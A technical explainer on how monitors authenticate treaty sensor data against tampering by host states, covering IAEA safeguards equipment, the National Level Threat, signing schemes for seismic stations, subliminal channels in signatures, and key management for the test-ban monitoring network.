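# Authenticating treaty sensor data against tampering by the host state

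## What a monitor has to trust between a sensor and a verdict

Some treaties allow one party to put cameras, radiation detectors and other sensors in buildings that another party owns and runs. The host is the state where the equipment stands, including the company or agency that operates the site. The monitor is the other state or international body that relies on the readings. The readings are meant to check the host's compliance, but the host controls the doors, power supply, cables and staff. Authentication covers the methods a monitor can use to satisfy itself that the readings are true.

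The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, faces this problem every day. It maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Much of its equipment runs with no inspector present, and some of it sends data straight to the agency's offices. In a 2025 report on its safeguards work, the IAEA put the availability of its digital cameras, unattended monitors and electronic seals above 99.9%. It calculates that figure from the number of system failures, so a camera that someone had tampered with but that kept delivering pictures would count as available.

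A second body of experience comes from arms control between the United States and Russia, where each side may inspect the other and the inspected object is often itself secret.

### The route of a reading

Around 2001 the United States was building a store at Mayak, in Russia, for up to 50 tons of plutonium from dismantled weapons. *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) describes how US inspectors might track the canisters there between visits. Suppose a neutron detector beside a doorway in such a store takes a reading as a worker wheels a canister through.

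Neutrons from the plutonium reach the detector, which gives off electrical pulses. A cable carries the pulses to a digitiser, a circuit that turns them into a count. A signing device attaches the time and a check value to the count. The record then travels over the host's network into an archive, and an analyst on the monitor's side compares it with the host's declaration that one canister moved through a particular door on a particular day.

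Several tools protect this route. A cryptographic key is a number used to make or verify check values. A digital signature is a check value that only the holder of a private key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can verify. A message authentication code is a similar check value, but the sender and receiver use the same secret key to make and verify it. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a closure but, unlike a lock, doesn't stop them from opening it. A tamper-indicating enclosure is a housing built so that any entry leaves evidence.

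At each step the host has something it could change, and the answer differs from step to step:

| Step | What the host could do | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical event | Shield the canister, or bring in another radiation source | Seals on the canisters, a second kind of sensor, checks of the surroundings |
| Sensor | Swap in a doctored copy, or cut the power until the batteries run out | Examination of the instrument, an enclosure, backup power |
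| Cable | Cut it, short it, or feed in false pulses | Tamper-indicating conduit, or a much shorter cable |
| Digitiser | Alter its software | The same enclosure, and comparison of the software with a trusted copy |
| Signing device | Extract the key and sign invented readings | An enclosure that detects entry, and careful key management |
| Network | Alter, replay or withhold records | Check values and time stamps for the first two; agreed rules on gaps for the third |
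| Archive | Edit or delete old records | Verifying the check values again, and a copy inside the instrument |
| Analyst's comparison | Fit the declaration to readings it has already seen | Declaration first, data afterwards |

Until the sensor data is signed, the monitor depends on physical protection. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) required a tamper-indicating enclosure or conduit around every sensor, every cable carrying raw data, every stored key and every cabinet that processes data before signing. After signing, the monitor relies on the mathematics of the signature, so the records can run through unprotected cables. In at least one installation, they cross the host country's network and are stored on its computers.

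Engineers therefore try to sign data as close to the sensor as they can. Tolk and his colleagues described a system designed with long cable runs between the sensors and the digitising electronics and no protective conduit. The facility later had to retrofit several hundred metres of conduit. It also had to add sealed junction boxes, because workers can only pull cable through a limited length of conduit at a time. Inspectors then had more surfaces and seals to check. Moving the electronics nearer to the sensors at the design stage would have avoided much of this.

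A check value doesn't help with the first row of the table. If the host has wrapped the canister in shielding, the detector will report a low count and the signing device will sign it, producing an authentic record of a misleading measurement. Geelhood and colleagues listed several such tricks for Mayak: shielding the radiation sensors so that they never trigger the cameras, "accidentally" cutting signal wires, and hanging a picture of the normal scene in front of a lens. Some of these would still leave signs of interference if used alone, but the team thought a host could combine them to move canisters around undetected unless the monitor also sealed the storage shafts. This was the judgement of experienced engineers, not a trial result, but it explains why they wanted overlapping coverage, with seals as the main protection, video backing up the seals, and cameras facing each other.

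The last row is easy to miss because nobody touches any equipment. Every measurement has some error, so a host that holds 100 kilograms of material and sees the monitor's instrument read 98 can declare 98, remove two kilograms, and show no discrepancy. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, therefore advised the IAEA to share no data until the operator has made its declaration, and to treat any data that leaves an enclosure unencrypted as already shared.

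### Host, monitor and two meanings of authentication

The monitor needs enough evidence to judge compliance, while the host wants to demonstrate its compliance without revealing anything the agreement does not cover. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, described a process for each side. Certification gives the host confidence that the equipment is safe to use in its facility and will not reveal sensitive information beyond what the parties agreed. Authentication gives the monitor confidence that the equipment is correct and complete, and that nobody has altered it to give a false impression of compliance. Brotz reduced both to a test of whether the equipment does what the parties agreed and nothing else. An extra function could be a hidden transmitter that serves the monitor, or a hidden way of faking results that serves the host. Marleau (2015),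 in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, added that both processes apply to the whole system and not just to the hardware.

Brotz's definition concerns equipment. "Authentication" also has an older, narrower meaning in cryptography, and the two meanings have caused much confusion. Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001) warned in *Authentication Procedures*, a report for a US government task force, that American specialists applied the word to equipment, while the IAEA applied it to the validity of data and used "vulnerability assessment" for the equipment. Kouzes and Fuller (2001) repeated the warning in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, presented at an IAEA symposium in Vienna.

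The difference has narrowed but not disappeared. The IAEA's current safeguards glossary (2022) defines authentication measures as those that assure the agency that information is genuine and comes from a particular piece of equipment. It has a separate entry for vulnerability assessment, a formal evaluation of how secure the equipment is. Tolk, Merkle and the IAEA's Aparo had already used "authentication" to mean the whole process of making a system trustworthy, and Tolk's *Authentication in Arms Control* (2015) gave the word both meanings.

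Equipment authentication is how the monitor gains confidence that an instrument works as agreed and that nobody has altered it. Data authentication is the cryptographic check that a reading came from the named sensor at the stated time and has not changed since. A monitor can have authenticated data without authenticated equipment, because a rigged detector with an intact signing device produces false readings that still pass the cryptographic check.

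### The adversary the IAEA assumes

How much protection a monitor needs depends on the adversary. For equipment design and vulnerability testing, the IAEA assumes what Tolk and Zendel called the "National Level Threat", in practice the facility operator backed by its government. This adversary knows everything about the system except the passwords and the secret or private keys. It can probably obtain a copy of the equipment and practice attacks on it. It has a nation's computing power and experts in cryptography and in breaking into systems, and it may know of unpublished flaws in operating systems.

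The host state's physical means are just as extensive. It can make exact counterfeits of enclosures and other parts that tampering might damage. It has complete access to everything outside the sealed housings, including all communication and signal cables. It can measure stray electromagnetic emissions to learn, for instance, when a triggered measurement is taking place. It can influence a measurement by adding shielding or building sophisticated radiation sources. It also has plenty of time at the site to watch how the equipment responds to conditions it controls.

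Keeping the design secret does not protect the monitor against such an opponent. Checking for a broken casing is also a weak test for tampering, since the host can fit a perfect new one, so an enclosure needs some feature that the host cannot reproduce. The equipment's normal operation can also give the host useful information. If a motion sensor sets off a camera and the host can detect the trigger signal, the host can find out by trial how slowly a person must walk to avoid being filmed. Tolk and Zendel wanted trigger signals disguised for this reason.

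At Mayak, Geelhood and colleagues considered two adversaries, a state diverting a significant amount of plutonium and a group of well-placed insiders taking between one and ten canisters. Seals supplied by the host had little value against the state, which could easily get identical replacements, but they had some value against insiders who did not control the supply of seals.

States that cooperate with the IAEA tend to find this insulting. Tolk and Zendel reported that partners often ask "Why don't you trust us?" and replied that the trust these partners have in mind would let them alter the equipment or the data, so the agency's conclusions would no longer be independent. Only a directive from the IAEA's director general could grant such trust. Without one, staff must view the partner as a potential adversary. People also ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the agency's equipment.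 Tolk and Zendel wrote that where adequate protection is missing, the only valid answer is "I don't know."

They gave no case of a state actually doing any of these things. The National Level Threat is a rule for designers and includes no estimate of how often hosts cheat. Treating it as a design rule seems right, because a record of no detected tampering means little if the equipment could not have detected any.

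### Who examines the equipment last

Even after both sides have examined an instrument and found it sound, neither can be sure of it once the other has had it alone for an afternoon.

The monitor fears a "hidden switch", which *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) describes as a feature that lets the adversary make the equipment behave correctly during tests and give altered results in actual use. A radio signal or a particular set of circumstances might trigger it. Testing the instrument with known samples will not expose the switch, because only the host knows the trigger, and the host will not supply it during a test. The monitor has to take apart the instrument, or at least an identical one.

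The host also worries that the instrument could leak information. In Tolk's account, the host would test it for radio emissions, high-frequency signals on the cables and sound before certifying it. The host would also look for indirect leaks. For example, if the instrument stops counting early when it has enough data, the length of the measurement reveals the strength of the source. Once the host has finished, only its own trusted personnel may have unsupervised access to the instrument. That rule is reasonable for the host, but it gives the host the time alone with the instrument that the monitor fears.

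*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) puts this clash at the centre of the problem. When the object to be measured is a nuclear weapon or part of one, both parties will insist on the last private inspection of the equipment, but, as the slides by MacArthur and colleagues put it, they "Can't both have it last". In practice the host usually gets it. Kouzes and Fuller accepted that the monitor never has the last private access before a classified measurement. Buying commercial equipment does not solve this, because Brotz treats whichever party last had sole control of the equipment as its supplier. A commercial detector that the host bought and kept ready therefore counts as the host's detector.

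The conflict between host and monitor is sharpest when the measurement itself is secret. Both can look at all the relevant data from a drum of nuclear waste, so the host has less to fear from the monitor's instrument. In most IAEA inspections, the agency designs, builds and authenticates the equipment before the host can certify it. Measuring a warhead component requires an information barrier, a combination of technology and procedures that withholds the raw data and releases only an agreed result, such as a red or green light. The barrier also deprives the monitor of the data that would best reveal a faulty or rigged instrument, so the better it protects the host, the more the monitor must rely on having examined the equipment.

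The host and the monitor largely agree on design. MacArthur and colleagues started from fourteen design principles, among them simplicity, modularity and full documentation, and found two that served only the host and two that served only the monitor. Both sides also reject "black boxes", components from the other party that they do not fully understand. The slides apply this to secret keys, which is a problem because a device cannot sign anything without a key that somebody keeps secret. One response is to sign the readings in a way that still lets the host read them. To address the question of who has last access to the equipment, the usual proposal is that the host certifies several identical copies and the monitor randomly picks one to use and another to take home and dismantle.

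MacArthur and colleagues saw two restraints on a host that might exploit its position. The host will be the monitor on the next visit, and the current monitor can veto any design that doesn't satisfy it. The first restraint applies only to reciprocal treaties; a state under IAEA inspection does not inspect the IAEA in return. The second is weaker if the host would welcome a failure of monitoring. The paper set that case aside by assuming that both parties are committed to the agreement. That assumption is reasonable for people designing an instrument together, but it is much more trusting of the host than the National Level Threat.

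### What an honest host gains

All these measures require the host to spend money, provide escorts and give up access to its own rooms. One benefit for a host with nothing to hide is protection against false accusation. Tolk, Merkle and Aparo pointed out that in an unauthenticated system, a data error or interference by an unknown third party can put a legitimate facility under suspicion of diverting nuclear material. The facility then bears the cost and disruption of clearing its name. If the records are authentic, the monitor can at least rule out interference with them after signing and look for a fault elsewhere.

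A break in the record creates a lot of extra work even when nobody makes an accusation. When a seal is broken, the IAEA verifies the material itself, although it does not treat the broken seal as proof that material is missing. Geelhood and colleagues noted that if the only monitoring system in a nuclear store failed, inspectors might have to verify every item again.

The measurement system's credibility matters to the host as well. Geelhood and colleagues argued that if the monitor cannot establish that the system is credible, it would do better to trust the host's declaration about the canisters, which costs far less than trusting the host's declaration about the measurement system. An honest host would then have paid for the sensors and put up with inspectors, but still have only its own word as evidence.

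## Signing readings that the host can also read

In the early 1970s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, were designing seismic stations for a proposed treaty banning all nuclear tests. The United States would bury seismometers on Soviet territory to detect underground explosions, and the Soviet Union would probably bury its own on US territory. Adleman and Rivest (1978), in *The Use of Public Key Cryptography in Communication System Design*, reported that the technology for burying the instruments and making them tamperproof apparently existed, which left the transmissions as the remaining worry.

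If a station sent its readings as plain numbers, the host could set off a bomb and replace them with an hour of readings from quiet ground. Encrypting the readings would prevent this, but the host would then have a rival's device on its territory sending messages that it couldn't read and that might contain intelligence rather than seismic data. The two sides needed authentication without secrecy, which lets the monitor verify that a message is genuine while the host can read all of it. Gustavus Simmons, who worked on the problem at Sandia for nearly two decades, writes in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* that the seismic stations were apparently the first application to require it.

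### A shared key, released afterwards

In 1972 the open literature described only cryptography with a single shared key. With such a key, the sender can leave the reading unencrypted and attach a message authentication code. Simmons explained the mechanism with a procedure that the US Treasury required for electronic funds transfers. The sender splits the message into 64-bit blocks, combines the first block with a secret starting value, and encrypts the result. The sender then combines that output with the second block, encrypts again, and repeats this through the last block. The final output is the code. It depends on every bit of the message, so someone who alters one digit without knowing the key has one chance in 2^64 of guessing the new code.

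The host can now read the seismic data at once, but without the key it can't confirm that the short string of bits leaving the country with every message is only a check value. The same calculation is used to make and check a code, so a host that had the key in advance could attach a valid code to an invented reading.

Simmons and two colleagues, Stewart and Stokes, found a compromise in 1972. The station would make its code much shorter than the message, and the monitor would hand over each key after it was retired. The host could then recompute the old codes and check them against the ones it had recorded. Simmons noticed that both sides would be relying on the same calculation being hard. To forge a reading, the host would have to work out the current key from the messages and codes it had seen. To disguise a secret message as a code, the monitor would have to find a key that turned that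 particular reading into the secret message.

The weakness is that the host has to take the codes on trust until the key arrives. If it then discovers that they contained something else, that information has already been sent. Adleman and Rivest described a version in which the United States surrendered its key at the end of each month. The people involved apparently found a month too long, but thought that more frequent exchanges would make handling the keys unacceptably risky.

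Simmons was more hopeful about shortening the wait. The station could generate a fresh key for each short block of data, and the host could receive the old keys after little more than the time a signal takes to make a round trip by satellite. Even then, he conceded, the host would be at greater risk than the monitor for part of every cycle, and no single-key scheme seemed able to eliminate that period.

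### Separate keys for reading and writing

Public-key cryptography, which appeared in the open literature later in the 1970s, uses one key to turn a message into a ciphertext and a different key to turn it back. Nobody can feasibly calculate the first key from the second. Rivest and Adleman were two of the three inventors of RSA, the best-known public-key system. In RSA, the station treats the message as a number, raises it to a secret power, divides by a large published number n and keeps the remainder. Anyone can recover the message by raising that remainder to a second, published power, dividing by n and keeping the new remainder. To work out the secret power from the published one, an attacker needs the two prime numbers that multiply to give n.

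Adleman and Rivest applied this to the seismic station. The United States puts the secret key inside the buried instrument and gives the other key to the Soviet Union. Both countries can decode every transmission as it is sent, but the Soviet Union can't produce one.

Simmons's design was similar, with a private key that would be erased if anyone tampered with the package. The host could hold each transmission in a buffer, decode it, and release it only after finding nothing except seismic data and the agreed formatting. Third parties could have the public key too. Since the host gets the public key before the first message, it no longer has to trust the monitor for a month, or even for the length of a satellite relay.

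In this early form, the station encrypts the whole message, and the ciphertext serves as the signature. Most modern systems send the message unencrypted and attach a separate signature, which has the same effect for the host and the monitor.

### Guessing, replaying and the use of agreed bits

Decoding a ciphertext with the public key always gives some number, even if the ciphertext is rubbish, so the monitor needs a way to recognise a genuine message. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gave a small example in which the reading is a 48-bit number. The station adds 16 zeros, as agreed beforehand, and encrypts the resulting 64 bits with the private key. The monitor accepts a message only if it decodes to a number ending in 16 zeros.

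Of the 2^64 possible ciphertexts, 2^48 will pass, so a host that sends one at random succeeds with probability 2^48/2^64 = 1/2^16, or 1 in 65,536.

A host with the public key can do better than sending blind guesses, which Simmons took to be its best option. It can decode guesses privately and send the first one whose decoded form ends in 16 zeros. That takes about 65,536 attempts on average, which is very little work for a computer. The host still can't choose the reading, and the random 48-bit number it gets would not be much help in imitating quiet ground. But a monitor shouldn't accept random numbers as genuine readings, and 16 agreed bits are too few to prevent that when the host can test its guesses. With a single-key code, the host can't run this search because it has no key to test with.

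A host could also cheat without guessing, by recording a signed hour of quiet ground in March and sending it again during a nuclear test in June. The recording would be genuine and its signature valid. Simmons's station therefore included its identification number, the date, the clock time and a message number in what it encrypted. The monitor can recognize an old recording by its date and time. The identification number prevents the host from passing off readings from a distant, quiet station as readings from the one near the test site. The message numbers run in sequence, so the monitor can see when a message is missing or has arrived twice.

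These details also make guessing harder, because the monitor knows in advance roughly what they should be. If 32 more bits have to match, the host's private search grows from about 65,000 attempts to about 280 trillion (2^48). The host may delay messages while it reads them, so the monitor has to allow for late arrival, but the delay doesn't change the time recorded inside the signed message. All this assumes that the station's clock is right, and a clock set by an outside signal can be fed false inputs, like any other sensor.

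### How certain the mathematics can be

The numbers above depend on the host being unable to calculate the private key. Simmons distinguished schemes of this kind, which are secure because the calculation would take too long, from schemes that stay secure however much computing power the opponent has. In his smallest example of the second kind, a sender tells a receiver to buy or sell a stock and attaches the label "Hi" or "Lo" to the instruction. Beforehand, the two secretly toss a coin twice. The first toss fixes the correct label for "buy" and the second fixes the correct label for "sell". An opponent who intercepts "Buy-Hi" learns the first toss but not the second, so if they substitute a "sell" message, it will fail half the time, no matter how powerful their computer is.

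If the sender and receiver choose among N possible secret rules, an opponent with unlimited computing power can always deceive them with a probability of at least 1 divided by the square root of N. If they choose among four rules by tossing two coins, that probability is at least one half. The standard American cipher of the time had 2^56 keys, which gives a limit of about four in a billion. Simmons found that in practice the opponent's chance of success against a code based on this cipher was eight or nine orders of magnitude lower than that, because an opponent who had seen a genuine message could in principle identify the key but couldn't carry out the calculation.

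The unconditional schemes use up secret key material quickly, since each set of coin tosses can authenticate only one message. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, puts the volume of seismic data at around 100 million bits a day. Anderson gives this volume as one reason the designers chose RSA over one-time codes. The other was that the two sides had no third party they both trusted.

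### Convincing somebody other than the monitor

The monitor knows a signed reading is genuine because only its station has the private key. But the monitor built the station and installed the key, so it could also have signed a fake reading in its own laboratory. If a reading shows a forbidden explosion, the host can call it a fabrication, and the monitor can't prove otherwise.

Whether this matters depends on how the monitor plans to respond to a violation. Simmons's example of a unilateral response was the US decision to resume atmospheric tests in 1962, after the Soviet Union broke a joint moratorium in 1961. A government that plans to act alone only has to convince itself, but one that wants to take its case to the United Nations needs evidence that it could not have forged.

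Anderson writes that a party could also disown its own signature by announcing that the official in charge of the key had defected, so that anyone might have signed the message. In his account, the seismic package generates its keys internally after both sides have sealed it, so no official has a copy to take.

Simmons's solution was to chain several signing devices. The monitor, the host and one or more arbiters each build their own device and give it a private key that nobody else has. The first device encrypts the reading, the second encrypts the output of the first, and so on. All the participants share their public keys, so anybody can decrypt the layers in reverse order and read the result. The devices can use different algorithms and key lengths.

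A forger would need every private key in the chain. Suppose there are three signing devices, and the host publishes its private key to discredit an embarrassing reading. The other two layers are still intact, and no outsider could have produced both. If the host and the arbiter conspire against the monitor, the monitor can still rely on its own layer. In the worst case, where all the others conspire against it, the monitor would know which messages were genuine but might be unable to persuade impartial observers. It would have been in that position from the start with only its own signing device.

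Simmons also considered combining the parties' secrets into one key for a single device, but practical difficulties over trust in the equipment ruled this out. With separate devices, each party needs to trust only the one it built, provided that device can compare the stream it is signing with the sensor's output. Otherwise the party that built the first device could feed a false reading to all the rest. Simmons's devices took in data as well as each other's ciphertexts, which would make this comparison possible.

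In 1988 *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* presented the chain as a complete technical solution. The paper assumes that a suitable data-acquisition system already exists and that any deception will take the form of forging, changing or retransmitting data. These are large assumptions, because they leave out rigged sensors and shielded sources. The scheme also requires the parties to seal several foreign devices, each containing a secret, into the same borehole. MacArthur and colleagues found when they looked at warhead measurements that neither side likes such black boxes. The host has a particular reason to worry about the monitor's devices.

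### Messages hidden in valid signatures

A transmission can carry hidden information even if the host decodes it and finds only a correct reading, the right date and 16 zeros. Simmons showed that this is possible when the station can encrypt the same reading in more than one acceptable way, because its choice between the versions can carry information. He called this a subliminal channel and introduced it in 1983 with a story about two prisoners. A warden lets them exchange messages as long as he can read everything. They agree because they need to plan an escape, and they hide the plan in the part of each message that proves who sent it.

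The simplest version carries one bit. The monitor tells the host that there is one private encryption key when there are two. Either key turns the reading into a ciphertext that the host can decode correctly with the public key. The station uses the first key to send a hidden 0 and the second to send a hidden 1. To recover the hidden bit, the monitor decodes the reading, encrypts it with each private key, and checks which result matches the transmission.

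The hidden bit makes forgery easier because every reading now has two acceptable ciphertexts. In the example with 16 zeros, a random forgery passes with probability 2 × 2^48/2^64, or 1 in 32,768. The monitor has given up one bit of protection against forgery in exchange for one bit of secret communication.

Some signature systems can carry a hidden message of far more than one bit, without this loss. In ElGamal, the signer picks a new random number for each signature, so one message has many valid signatures. Simmons replaced the random number with the hidden message. Readers can follow the method with very small numbers, using remainders after division by 23.

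The public values are the prime 23 and the base 5. The private key is 7. The public key is the remainder when 5^7 is divided by 23, which is 17. The station has to sign the overt message 9 and hide the message 3. The hidden number must share no factor with 22 (one less than the prime), and 3 is acceptable.

The first half of the signature, x, is the remainder when 5^3 = 125 is divided by 23:

x = 10

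The second half, y, has to satisfy an equation in which the two sides leave the same remainder after division by 22:

9 = 7 × 10 + 3 × y

Since 70 leaves a remainder of 4, the product 3 × y has to leave 5. So y is 9, because 3 × 9 is 27, which is 22 + 5. The signature is (10, 9).

The host checks the signature with the public key. It computes 17^10, which leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 23, and 10^9, which leaves 20. The product of these remainders is 80, which leaves 11. The host then computes 5^9 from the overt message, and this also leaves 11, so the signature is valid.

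The monitor, which knows the private key 7, can also recover the hidden message. It subtracts 7 × 10 from the overt message 9 and gets −61, which leaves a remainder of 5 after division by 22. The hidden message times 9 must leave the same remainder. To undo the multiplication by 9, the monitor multiplies by 5, since 9 × 5 = 45 leaves 1. This gives 5 × 5 = 25, which leaves 3, the hidden message.

An honest station might have picked 3 at random and produced the same signature. If it had picked 13, the signature would have been (21, 8), which also passes the host's test. In this tiny example the host could find the 3 by trying successive powers of 5 until it reached 10. With a prime hundreds of digits long, it couldn't. Even if the host could recover the number, a hidden message that the station had encrypted first would look like any other random number.

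In a full-sized system the hidden message can be about as long as the overt one. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* explains that the person reading the hidden message must have the sender's private signing key, and could therefore forge the sender's signature. This is a drawback for ordinary users but hardly matters in a treaty station, because the monitor owns the station and may well have installed the key itself.

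If the package generates its own key and never reveals it, the monitor can't use this method unless the key leaks out. But a slower method doesn't need the private key. Anderson illustrates it with the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), a US standard related to ElGamal. By prior agreement with an accomplice, the station might use bits 72 to 81 of part of the signature to carry the message. It tries random numbers until those ten bits match the message, which takes about a thousand attempts. Anybody who knows which bits to check can read it. Simmons (1994) titled his paper on the standard *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA*.

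### The Minuteman silos

In the best-known story about subliminal channels, just ten bits would have been enough to defeat the purpose of an arrangement.

According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), in 1978 the United States, the host in this case, was considering a plan that would let the Soviet Union check how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. In Anderson's version, giant trucks would shuffle 100 missiles among the silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000. A Soviet sensor package in each silo would detect whether a missile was present, sign that one bit and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring facility. The signature had to be one that the United States couldn't forge.

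If each Soviet package could hide ten bits in its signature, it could identify its own silo, because ten bits can distinguish 1,024 places. The Soviets would then know which 100 silos to target. Simmons discovered that signatures could carry this information undetected. He recalled that the earliest channels could hide only a couple of bits, but by 1998 the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred.

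This history may not be fully reliable. SALT II, the 1979 treaty often linked to the story, did not require the United States to cut its Minuteman force to 100 missiles. Simmons may have confused Minuteman with the MX, a newer missile that the United States also considered moving among shelters. He wrote his detailed account some twenty years after the events, using old notes that he no longer fully understood. The account doesn't explain the original technique clearly enough for others to reconstruct it with confidence. Anderson's chapter retells Simmons's account, so it isn't independent confirmation.

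It is also unclear how much danger there was. By Simmons's own account, the National Security Agency accepted that the leak was possible in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice, and the plan was abandoned because of its cost. The mathematics of the ElGamal example holds whether or not anyone ever intended to move Minuteman missiles by truck.

### Taking the choice away from the signer

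The most direct remedy is a signature scheme that gives the signer nothing to choose. Anderson recommends a deterministic scheme such as RSA. In basic RSA, each message has exactly one valid signature for a given public key, so a host that checks the signature also confirms that the station didn't pick it from several valid ones. Versions of RSA that add random padding before signing lose this advantage.

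A station using DSA could also calculate its "random" number from the message by a fixed rule. But the host can't confirm this without the private key, so a dishonest station could ignore the rule and still produce valid signatures.

Another remedy is to let the host contribute to the random number. *Applied Cryptography* describes such a procedure for DSA. The station chooses a secret number and sends the host a value computed from it, which commits the station to its choice. The host replies with its own number, and the station signs using the product of the two. The host can calculate the first half of the signature from the station's earlier value and its own number, and it rejects any signature that doesn't match. The station can't steer the result because it committed to its number before seeing the host's.

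Only the host gets this assurance, because a record of the exchange would not prove to anyone else that the signature contains no hidden message. The procedure also lets the host hide its own messages in the station's signatures, by trying different contributions until the result suits it. Simmons named this the "Cuckoo's Channel". It seems a small worry in a treaty, since a host state has many other ways to send messages abroad.

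*Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) gives the host a more active part, as an "active warden" who stands between the station and the monitor and alters their messages as they pass. The station sends the reading, followed by a number calculated from a secret value. The warden multiplies that number by a random one and passes on the product. The monitor sends back a random string of bits as a challenge, and the station answers with a number that it can calculate only with the private key. The warden checks the answer, multiplies it by a matching random factor and forwards it. The monitor's test still works because the warden's factor affects both sides of the equation, but the multiplication scrambles anything the station tried to hide in its numbers.

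The monitor's challenges could carry hidden instructions to the station, so Desmedt added steps in which the warden helps randomise the challenges too. The monitor still doesn't have to trust the host to be truthful, because the host can't answer the challenges without the private key.

Desmedt's method requires several rounds of live, two-way communication for each message, and it leaves the monitor with nothing to show a third party, because the proof is good only once. This makes it a poor fit with Simmons's chain, which was meant to produce evidence for outsiders. Desmedt extended the method to lasting signatures but described that version as less practical. For a station that sends readings all day, a deterministic signature looks much simpler.

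Desmedt acknowledged that two ways to leak information remained. A station can deliberately spoil an exchange so that the warden has to stop it, and the interruption conveys one bit. The host would notice and could complain. The monitor couldn't be sure the station had caused the interruption, because anybody on the line could have. The designers can also hide information in the public key when they choose it. A key stays the same for a long time, so it can't carry information about new events, but it could contain a fixed fact such as the number of a silo.

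A station might also leak information outside the digits of the signature, by sending a message a few thousandths of a second early or late or by varying the radio signal slightly. Simmons had already proposed an active intermediary to counter such analogue channels. The host can receive the message, store the bits and retransmit them with its own equipment and timing, though this gives it more opportunity to hold messages back.

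Secret data can also be hidden in the readings themselves. The last few digits from a sensitive seismometer are mostly noise, and a station could be built to replace them with encrypted data that looks just as random. The signature would be valid and unique, and the reading would look plausible to the host. To rule this out, the host has to examine the station before the parties seal it, or put an instrument it trusts beside the station and compare the results.

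## Managing keys at unattended stations

A host that obtains a station's private key can sign any readings, and they will all pass the monitor's check. The key has to be kept where the signing happens, so it may be in the host's country for years with nobody from the monitor's side at the station.

The largest network with this problem is the International Monitoring System, which looks for signs of nuclear explosions under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its "waveform" stations record vibrations in the ground, oceans and air, and its radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles. The data go to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which belongs to the treaty organisation, CTBTO. Member states can also check the data at their own national data centres. A working group of member states sets the data requirements and CTBTO's secretariat checks that stations meet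 them, but the station operators generally belong to the host country.

The Sandia report *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public-key authentication for treaties with many members. With a shared key, every government able to check a reading could also forge one.

Using public keys also requires someone to establish trust in how the keys are made and distributed, as Craft pointed out in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*. Analysts in Vienna need to know that the private key that produced a valid signature is inside the equipment in the vault, not on a laptop in the host's defence ministry.

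### At the sensor, the station computer or the national centre

The earliest practical place to sign the data is the digitiser, which turns the sensor's voltage into numbers. Guralp Systems' *CD1.1 User Manual* (2010) describes the signing process in the network's data format. Each transmission, or frame, contains subframes with data from individual channels. For each subframe, a hardware unit calculates a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the data change), signs it and appends the signature. The sender can also sign the whole frame.

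A valid subframe signature ties the data to a particular digitiser. The host could still interfere with the sensor or the cable connecting it to the digitiser, for instance by disconnecting the seismometer and feeding in a recorded signal.

If the station computer signs the data instead, the host can also change the data on their way from the digitiser, or change the program that handles them. The host can then insert an old recording of quiet ground by copying a file. The advantage of signing on the station computer is that one program can serve many makes of instrument. CTBTO's program, the Standard Station Interface, collects, signs, buffers and transmits data. *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software*, by Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues, counted more than 100 sites that use it.

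If data were signed only at the national data centre, the host could alter them anywhere between the station and the centre. Its staff could also edit the data on the centre's computers before signing, and the signature would show only that the government had endorsed the result. If the station signs the data first and the national centre just passes them on, the centre can still delay or drop them, but it can't change them unnoticed. Signed data from a US station at Mina, Nevada, passed through the US national centre in this way when Sandia tested the station's authentication around 2000.

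Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, describe an early system for signing sensor data from around the world. They don't name the organisation, but its mix of atmospheric, ocean and ground sensors and its mutually suspicious member states closely match those of the test ban network. The designers wanted to sign data at the moment of observation and as near the source as possible, but some instruments were deep underground or on the seabed, where a signing device was impractical.

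### From key generation to revocation

The operator first uses a security token, such as a smart card, to generate a key pair. According to Guralp's manual, the private key stays in the token's hardware, where the operator can use it but nobody can retrieve it.

Generating keys in software weakens this protection. Guralp Systems' *CMG-DCM User Manual*, which covers another unit, tells operators to do this if the token's program is missing or doesn't work. The key then exists in the computer's memory, where an operator could copy it.

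The equipment then produces a certificate request containing the public key and details of the station, operator and sensor. It signs the request with the new private key to prove that the sender has that key. The signature doesn't prove that the key is in a token, or that nobody has another copy. Some of the instruments in Crawford and Chadwick's account were too limited to produce a standard request, so observers at the site read out the public key, checked it and sent it on in messages they signed themselves.

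A certificate authority then issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to that station. Whoever controls the authority could certify a fake station, so the member states didn't want one person to control it. The designers considered threshold cryptography, which splits a key so that, for example, three of five officials must take part in every signature. But researchers had shown that colluding officials could forge signatures in some of these schemes, and no practical version existed for DSA.

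Several governments preferred DSA because its keys can only sign, while RSA keys can also encrypt, and many countries were worried about exporting encryption. The organisation therefore chose DSA, whose signatures can carry hidden messages.

The designers used an administrative procedure instead of splitting the key. A team at the station generated the key pair and vouched for the public key in signed messages. Several officers at the key management centre then had to approve the same request before the authority's computer would issue a certificate.

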